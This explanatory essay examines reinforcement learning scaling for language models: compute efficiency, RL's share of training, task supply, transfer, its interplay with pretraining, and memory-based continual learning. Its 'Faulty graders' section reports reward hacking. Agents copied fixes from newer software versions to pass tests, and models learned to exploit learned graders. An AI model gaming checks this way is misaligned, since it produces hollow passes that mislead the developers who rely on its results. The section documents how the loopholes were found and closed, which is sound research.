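Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability. His main evidence is the pair of AIME graphs in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Their compute axes have no numbers, but Ord worked out that each covers about a factor of 100. Increasing the compute used for thinking by that factor raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%.

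Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, so 10,000 times the RL compute gives the same gain as 100 times the thinking. A graph from o3's launch fits this estimate, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. Later comparisons fit too. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

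Pretraining compute usually increases a hundredfold between GPT generations. By earlier estimates, about 1,000 times as much inference compute would give the same improvement. From this, using his ratio of RL to inference scaling, Ord calculates that RL would need about 1,000,000 times as much compute to match it.

Developers could accept these poor returns because they started from so little. Tenfold increases in RL compute cost almost nothing until RL takes up a large part of the budget:

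| RL compute relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase is infeasible. He expected one more cheap tenfold increase at the leading companies. After that, further gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking.

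Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the slope comes from a few points on graphs without numbers, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it made up so little of the cost. Better algorithms can make the curve steeper. ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO's, although at a much smaller scale. Better and more varied tasks have probably also helped. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have made possible before, which a comparison of slopes on one mathematics exam can't show.

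The reply also disputes how long extra thinking stays expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, and that December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

Epoch AI is right that the slope is uncertain, but even a steeper slope wouldn't make RL a practical replacement for pretraining. If each tenfold increase in RL compute improved performance twice as much as Ord thinks, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000. For a company that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, that still means about 500 times the total training compute. Ord's slope describes what happens when a developer increases RL compute and little else, so his argument is weaker when applied to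 laboratories, which also improve the base model, the algorithms and the tasks. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

### RL's share of training compute

How much longer laboratories can scale up RL without adding much to total training compute depends on how much RL compute they already use, which few of them publish. R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI has said that o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1, but hasn't given either amount. In his illustration, Ord guesses that RL compute rose from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3.

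A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggests that the model's RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates of total training compute. If xAI had used as much compute for RL as for all of Grok 3's training, Grok 4 would have taken about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's base model may have taken less compute than Grok 3, the chart may have counted something other than FLOP, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too low.

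Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that RL compute could reach the level of total frontier training compute within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) still described laboratories as concentrating on increasing RL compute and credited this with the major recent gains.

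The most detailed recent disclosure on RL is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. RL cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. For Pro, 43.8% of the money went to generating attempts, 43.5% to updating the model and 12.7% to grading. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. After RL, Flash scored higher than Pro had before RL, although Flash has only about a third as many active parameters.

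*MiMo-V2.6* doesn't give the cost of pretraining, but it can be roughly estimated. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the cost per FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, that would be about $7 million, so RL cost about a third as much as pretraining. RL's share of the computation is far smaller. The report's timeline covers 30 RL steps of roughly 3 billion tokens each. At eight operations per active parameter per token (two to generate and six to train), those steps took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or less than half a percent of pretraining.

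RL does use chips less efficiently than pretraining, because models generate tokens one after another and chips can sit idle while the longest attempts finish. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so one of these assumptions may be badly wrong. By either measure, Xiaomi spent less on RL than on pretraining and could still increase it cheaply. (For small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for RL grows with the total budget, a question for the next section.)

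### The supply of useful tasks

Using more compute for RL requires enough tasks to train on. As the GRPO table shows, a task teaches the model something only if some attempts succeed and others fail. With 16 attempts, a task that the model solves half the time almost always produces a mix of successes and failures. The chance of a mix falls to 15% if the model solves the task 1% or 99% of the time, and to 1.6% if it solves it 0.1% of the time. Training on a useful task eventually makes it too easy. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

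For agents, each task needs an RL environment, which is a copy of the files, software and tools involved, plus a grader. Xiaomi built many of its coding environments from changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It restored each project to its state before the change, asked the model to make the change, and tested the result. The relevant tests had to fail before the original programmer's change and pass after it, with the same outcome in eight repeated runs.

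That didn't guarantee a fair test, so a coding agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent judged the attempts and compared its verdicts with the test results. The tests might be too strict if the second agent thought a failed solution was correct, or too lax if it thought a passing solution was wrong.

Training environments for office work took more effort to build. Xiaomi's agents created thousands of them by writing imitations of business software that run locally, filling these with consistent files and records, and drawing up grading checklists. Even so, coding made up 68% of the RL tasks, probably because it is the easiest kind of work to reproduce and check.

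### Faulty graders

RL reinforces whatever earns a high score, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In Xiaomi's early runs, agents that had to fix a bug in an old version of a program sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the fix. The tests passed, so training would have reinforced the copying.

Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted leftover files that revealed solutions, and had an agent search the environments for further loopholes. The agent found many that nobody had seen in training. Each round of repairs exposed more, and the team continued until the agent found none. During the final runs, confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts. This is a good result, but with about 25,000 attempts per step, up to 500 could have been cheats at each step. The figure also excludes any cheating that the graders missed.

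Learned graders have a similar weakness: DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them in large-scale RL. In R1's second RL stage, it used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked the same problem. This weakness makes RL harder to extend to writing or advice, where no simple rule separates good answers from bad ones.

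### One reward for a very long attempt

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that in RL, a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. Attempts in Xiaomi's training averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens.

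Plain GRPO gives all of those tokens the same advantage. If an agent spends an hour on a wrong idea and then fixes the bug, the update reinforces the wrong idea along with the fix. This misplaced credit averages out only over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

More detailed rewards help but take more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes rewards for the final outcome as easy to compute but weak, while models that score intermediate reasoning need their own inference compute. Xiaomi used an agent as a grader to compare attempts at a task and shift credit towards the better solutions among those that passed. In a test on Flash without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer until many hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. With the grader, the pass rate kept rising through step 52.

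Comparing information per token understates RL's value. A bit about whether a model's program works is more useful to a programmer than a bit about the next word of a web page. Small, targeted updates may also do less damage to what the model already knows.

### Transfer to tasks outside training

AI labs can't build an environment for every job, so the value of RL depends on how well the skills it teaches transfer to other tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel described the labs' bet that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks would acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended problem. He accepts that RL has made models better at long tasks, especially in coding, but doubts that it will generalise far enough.

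Patel mainly argues that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, yet AI has been slow to improve at operating computers. He thinks one underrated reason is that a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's real checkout at once, because Amazon would block them. Copies of websites would solve this, and he expects AI systems to build them soon. But an election, a court case or a new business happens once, over months or years, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

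Patel also cites Dario Amodei's remark that models may do worse on long inputs if they were trained on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones, but concedes he may be reading too much into it. The remark was about the length of text a model can handle, so it is weak evidence about whether planning skills transfer.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether RL training in one domain improves a model's performance in others. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, noted that earlier work had mostly tested RL-trained models in the same domains they were trained in. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding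 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding but didn't improve its performance on every task.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL changes which strategies a model tends to use. Its performance on a task outside the training set would then improve if the task requires strategies that training reinforced, and worsen if it requires ones that training suppressed. This would explain why the base model matters so much, since each model starts with different tendencies. Both models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained on a narrow set of tasks, so a frontier model with much broader training may generalise better.

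*MiMo-V2.6* reports more encouraging results for transfer between more similar settings. Xiaomi trained its model with four versions of the software that connects an agent to its tools, then tested it with three others, including the programs that OpenAI and Anthropic sell for coding. The average score with the unfamiliar software rose from about 50% to 66%. This shows that the model learned more than the quirks of one program. But the tasks were still coding tasks, so the results don't show that coding practice would help the model run a business.

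Laboratories' priorities also suggest that transfer is limited. According to Epoch AI, much of the work since o3 has gone into applying RL to areas beyond mathematics and coding, which would have been less necessary if training in those two fields had carried over well. Developers can widen a model's abilities this way wherever they can simulate the work. Where they can't, Patel expects models to learn from real use after release, which a later section discusses.

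## How pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other

Developers apply RL to a pretrained model, so the results depend partly on what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki sees RL as eliciting abilities that pretraining has already created. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, have argued for an "era of experience", in which AI systems learn by acting and seeing the results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Jingyan Shen and colleagues, illustrates Silver and Sutton's case with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only from games against itself and became stronger than a predecessor that had begun by imitating people. Language models can't yet skip imitation, because an untrained one would almost never produce an answer that earns a reward.

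The disagreement affects how developers should divide compute between pretraining and RL. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, a developer who wants new ones should put more into pretraining, but if RL can also discover abilities, it should get a larger share.

### Why more right answers can mean fewer solvable problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an influential case for the elicitation view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared the coverage (pass@k) of open models before and after RL, meaning the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark in the study when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about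 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented benchmark of 100 problems shows how both results can be true:

| Problems | Base model, one attempt | After RL, one attempt | Base model, 128 attempts | After RL, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 familiar | 40% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 that need an unusual approach | 5% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 12% |
| 20 out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
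| All 100 | 21.5% | 45% | 80% | 54% |

RL more than doubles the score with one attempt because the model becomes reliable on the familiar problems. This reliability doesn't raise pass@128, since the base model was already almost certain to solve each of those problems at least once in 128 attempts. RL also nearly eliminates the model's use of the unusual approach, and this lowers pass@128 by 26 points.

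Cheng and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing in the Qwen model they trained on mathematics. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after RL, and had a language model identify the strategy behind each answer. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the RL-trained model used a single strategy in all 16 answers.

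A model can also reach the correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the base model solved, but in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the RL-trained models used. They concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new kinds of reasoning.

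The measurements are convincing for these models, but the conclusion is too broad. A user who asks a question once gets little benefit from an ability that shows up in one answer out of a hundred. On long tasks, better reliability can also amount to a new ability. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake makes it fail, a model that gets each step right half the time would finish it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model finishes about 8% of the time, although it could already do every step before RL. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems with a single answer, and they suggest that longer interaction with an environment might let RL go beyond the base model's abilities.

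### When RL widens what a model can solve

Cheng and colleagues most often found, as Yue's team had, that RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Across the 240 questions, 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new to the base model, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

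Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the result can depend on what happens before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and substantially improved pass@32. These figures exclude the runs from the earliest versions that failed to improve. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that the solutions had left little for the model to discover through RL.

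Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models, so fine-tuning can't explain their mathematics results. The strength of the starting model is a better explanation. Their Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models already solved many of the problems given enough attempts, while Bansal and colleagues began with much weaker models. Bansal's team also stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for a base model to catch up.

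Longer RL may also help. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged RL (ProRL) can broaden the range of problems a model solves. According to Cheng and colleagues, the large gains generally came where the base model had solved few problems. However, long runs are hard to keep stable. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, continuing one run caused a sharp drop in the model's competitive programming score. In other runs, progress stalled as the model suddenly drifted away from the earlier version used as the reference for RL's drift penalty. The team restored stability by updating that reference version and resetting the optimizer, which allowed the model to keep improving. The main comparisons by Cheng and colleagues used only 200 training steps, so they may have missed abilities that take longer to develop.

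### Combining old skills into new ones

Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL can also create an ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. In their example, a model that can work out f(x) and g(x) separately learns to work out f(g(x)).

Later and parallel experiments suggest that this depends on the training tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice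 on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, whereas practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used RL to train models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, the models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and found solutions with structures they hadn't seen before. They learned solutions that split the work evenly between subtasks earlier than long, uneven ones, and some of the uneven ones remained difficult.

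RL may still need a few examples of combined skills to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems in fine-tuning learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had the individual skills but had seen no combined problems in fine-tuning did not improve with RL on the same tasks. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan's result. One likely reason is that the models almost never solved a combined problem, so they earned almost no reward. Starting RL with easier combinations might have avoided this.

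### A controlled test in chess

Pretraining data for language models are so large and varied that researchers can rarely tell whether an ability came from pretraining or from RL. Shen and colleagues used chess instead, where small models can learn something useful and a program can check every move. They trained their models in three stages:

1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict moves in human games, from a collection of 54 billion tokens.
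2. In fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. This chain of thought consists entirely of chess moves.
3. In RL, they attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct.

For the RL stage, the team used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and stopped pretraining at different points. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

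Pretraining loss closely predicted the puzzle score after RL. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 after 10²⁰, so models with lower loss almost always scored higher. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, with a correlation of 0.84 between this gain and the logarithm of the token count. Model size had a weaker effect on the gain.

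The split of compute that gave the best pass@1 shifted from pretraining towards RL as the budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, starting RL earlier didn't make up for the weaker base model, but as the budget grew, further pretraining brought diminishing returns. For the larger models, RL barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, so pretraining was often the better way to improve that measure.

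To see what RL had changed, Shen and colleagues estimated the probability that a 50-million-parameter model assigned to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, which helps explain why pass@16 improved so little.

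In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the right move almost none. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right one the most likely. If RL only sharpened the old probabilities, raising them all to a single power and rescaling them should reproduce the new ones. By the last step the team examined, the best-fitting power accounted for only 17% of the change.

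RL therefore did more than make the model's most likely moves even more likely. But the moves it reinforced already had some small probability at the start, so the result doesn't show that RL can find a move the model would never try. RL also made the models consider more alternatives and better moves, but hardly increased how far ahead they searched.

Shen and colleagues then checked the pattern on text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical material and saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. After fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems, versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the pattern, but the experiment covered only one model size and didn't test how best to split the budget.

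### Dividing a fixed budget

The chess results fit a simple formula:

$$\text{score} = f(L) + g \times (\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20)$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *f*(*L*) is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, *C*_RL is the RL compute, and *g* is the gain from a tenfold increase in it. The value of *g* grows with the logarithms of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, of model size. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the fitted curve is

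$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

Suppose a developer has 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a 50-million-parameter model. Pretraining takes 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, so the whole budget is enough for 10 billion tokens. Assume the loss would then be 0.52, of which 0.03 is due to limited data. In the chess models, this part is inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.679, which gives the other losses in the table. The values of *g* are approximations based on the difference between the published fits for 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP of RL.

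| RL share | Pretraining tokens | Loss | *f*(*L*) | Gain per tenfold RL compute | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 billion | 0.521 | 19.2% | 3.24 points | 10.0% |
| 20% | 8 billion | 0.525 | 18.4% | 3.15 points | 11.4% |
| 30% | 7 billion | 0.528 | 17.8% | 3.07 points | 11.5% |
| 50% | 5 billion | 0.538 | 16.0% | 2.85 points | 10.9% |
| 80% | 2 billion | 0.579 | 10.7% | 2.09 points | 7.3% |

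With a 30% share, RL gets 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 2.05 factors of ten below 10²⁰, so the predicted score is 17.8 − 2.05 × 3.07, or 11.5%. Any share between 20% and 40% gives a score within about 0.2 points of the best score. An 80% share gives a much lower score because the base model is too weak. This example ignores fine-tuning, which would take about 3% of the budget. Shen and colleagues use their full formula to predict that the best RL share rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

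These percentages don't apply to frontier models. The straight line is only a local approximation to the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues found for RL, so it must eventually fail. For a chess model with the lowest loss the fit allows, the approximation used here would predict a score of 103% after 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. Errors were also larger when predicting larger models from smaller ones within the experiments. The typical error was 4.8 points when predicting the results of all the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller ones, compared with 1.9 when predicting single runs from the rest. Chess also has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, needs no knowledge of the world, and benefits from extra pretraining data at a different rate from language.

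RL's share of compute may not keep rising, either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide compute between training stages, using a mathematical analysis of very simple networks. In this model, the best split always gives pretraining the largest share, but RL's share rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Longer fine-tuning before RL improves the final result, so the best split eventually gives fine-tuning more of the compute. Shen and colleagues kept fine-tuning fixed, so their experiments couldn't show this.

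The same model shows why RL needs a good start. An attempt consists of several yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. With 12 decisions, random guessing earns a reward once in 4,096 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the accuracy of each decision to 80%, about one attempt in 15 earns a reward. Patel and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real 1-billion-parameter language model, which at first made almost no progress with RL alone but improved quickly after some fine-tuning. The more errors the examples contain, the more of the budget should go to RL.

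### Why the two gains multiply

Better pretraining and more RL improve the score by more together than the sum of their separate gains. The fitted chess curves give these scores for the models in the table with the least and the most pretraining:

| Pretraining | 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL | 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| 9.5 billion tokens | 16.0% | 19.2% |

When the success rate starts at 8.6%, more RL alone adds 2.1 percentage points and more pretraining alone adds 7.3. Doing both adds 10.6 points, which is 1.2 more than the sum of the separate gains. The two effects multiply, and this is clearer in the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. More pretraining roughly doubles the odds, and ten times the RL compute multiplies them by about 1.25. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.5.

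The steeper gains from RL after more pretraining are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. When most puzzles are still too hard, raising the odds of solving them by the same factor adds more points to a stronger model's score. Near the top of the scale, it adds fewer points to a stronger model's score, and Shen and colleagues did find that their strongest models gained less from RL on easy puzzles. Their results show that pretraining raises the level from which RL starts, but they don't necessarily show that it makes a model learn faster from each attempt.

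The gain from RL also depends on the type of pretraining, and better data seems to increase it more reliably than model size does. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning, the gain from RL on competition problems grew substantially. When they instead made the model four times as large, it scored higher both before and after RL, but the gain barely changed.

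There is good evidence that pretraining and reinforcement learning make each other more effective in small models, since the effect appears in both chess and mathematics. Exactly how they combine is much less certain, and no laboratory has published a similar grid of experiments at frontier scale. OpenAI's recent mathematical results fit the pattern but can't confirm it, because the base model wasn't the only thing that changed.

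## Learning after release: context, memory and weight updates

A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so developers mostly discard the experience that builds up while people use it, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out. Continual learning would use that experience. The term means lasting improvement from new experience after the main training, without losing earlier abilities.

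*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, puts the idea into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is what the surrounding software stores outside the weights (such as notes or saved procedures), *e* is the new experience, and *U* is the rule that updates *θ* and *s*. In nearly all deployed systems *θ* never changes, so an agent can improve only through changes to *s*.

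### Why new training erases old abilities

Developers could in principle keep training a released model on whatever it encounters. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in small networks in 1989. It can happen even in a network with only two weights, whose output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0.

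| Training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On A, then on B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On A and B together | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on B lowers *w*₁ to 0, which makes the answer to A wrong. The last row shows that one pair of weights can solve both tasks. Training on B alone never reaches it, because *w*₂ has no effect on B and so never changes. Mixing in old examples, which researchers call replay, solves the problem here.

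Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured the same effect in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. After they taught it 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the score still fell by 71%.

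That test is harsh because each update contained only paraphrases of a single fact. Fine-tuning on more varied documents worked better, but the model still forgot. Replay helps, and *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found it critical for learning efficiently from an agent's past attempts. But as a model gains experience, it has to rehearse more old material. Lin and colleagues add that modern models go through many rounds of training, so a developer has to preserve the model's way of following instructions as well as its knowledge.

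### Learning within the context window

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the weights unchanged and put new material in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. A model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, as OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

Models can now use long contexts fairly reliably. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight "needles" in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in texts of up to a million. Finding something in a text is easier than learning a skill from it, so these scores are only an upper limit on how well a model can learn from a text that long.

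Each new token also takes more compute as the context grows. An agent that works for weeks therefore has to shorten its history at some point, usually by summarising it, which developers call compaction.

### Notes and external memory

An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back in later conversations. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a test of this on 97 tasks with Mistral Large, whose weights stayed fixed:

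| Memory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 3 of 97 |
| Built from the agent's experience | 10.3% | 3 of 97 |
| Built from instruction | 17.0% | 3 of 97 |
| Built by Anthropic's Sonnet | 28.9% | 9 of 97 |

Memory clearly helped, but the agent gained more from being told things than from experience, and neither made it reliable on more tasks. In the last row, the same model did far better with notes that a different model had written, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in working out what to write down.

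Notes can also be lost if a program overwrites them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. The researchers ran it on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. The model improved quickly on the financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE, which keeps a list of lessons and edits them one by one, was slightly more stable.

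The same researchers tested agents on chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a stronger agent's successes completed 60% of single steps, 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing history the agent must track. But if each step independently had a 60% chance of success, the agent would complete only 22% of three-step chains and 0.6% of ten-step chains, so the decline is weak evidence of a memory problem.

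*Continual Learning Exam* tests the use of notes in office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, with later assignments building on earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise a failed submission once. It completed 23% of the series.

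These scores mostly measure how well the agent does the work, not how much it learns. An agent could pass many assignments without learning anything, or learn well and still fail because the work was too hard. The benchmark's designers note that a proper test would compare the same agent with and without a memory reset before each series. They did compare two programs for running agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, using the same six models. On average, the models passed 28.2% of the assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of that gap, though the two programs surely differ in other ways.

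### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking evidence for memory outside the weights comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that an agent has to figure out as it plays. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software around a model. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the history when it gets long.

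Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at maximum effort, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a different effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and cost about a third less to run than with the Standard harness. On games it solved with both, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why keeping context matters, using the company's older model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. In OpenAI's own test, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games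 from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. NVIDIA says its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

Astra's weights were the same in both of ARC Prize's tests, so the whole difference in scores came from what the software let the model keep. A forecaster who compared one model's Standard score with a later model's Provider Adapter score would mistake a software change for progress in the model.

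It is less clear which part of the software mattered. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, although there should have been little reasoning to preserve at that setting. Compaction, or some other difference in how the software presented the model's history, may explain much of the gap. OpenAI also trains its models with their past reasoning available, so part of the gap may arise because the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on.

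Good memory wasn't enough on its own, either. Sol had both features but scored only 38.3%, far below Astra, so Astra must have been much better at using its memory. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games, while Astra's scores come from a semi-private set.

None of this is continual learning in the full sense. The memory helped Astra within a single game, but the result doesn't show that playing one game made Astra better at the next, or that it would remember anything a month later. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes it easier to tell what to remember than in most jobs.

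### Writing new material into the weights

Fine-tuning stores new material in the weights, where it lasts and takes up no context, but training on a text alone teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of the questions about a passage before training on it and 33.5% afterward.

That paper's method, SEAL, has the model write its own training data. The model lists implications of the passage and trains on those as well, which raised the score to 39.7%. The researchers then used RL to reward lists that led to better answers, and the score reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with implications written by the much stronger GPT-4.1. The model scored 43.8% after training on 200 passages together, but when it trained on passages one after another, it gradually got worse at the earlier ones.

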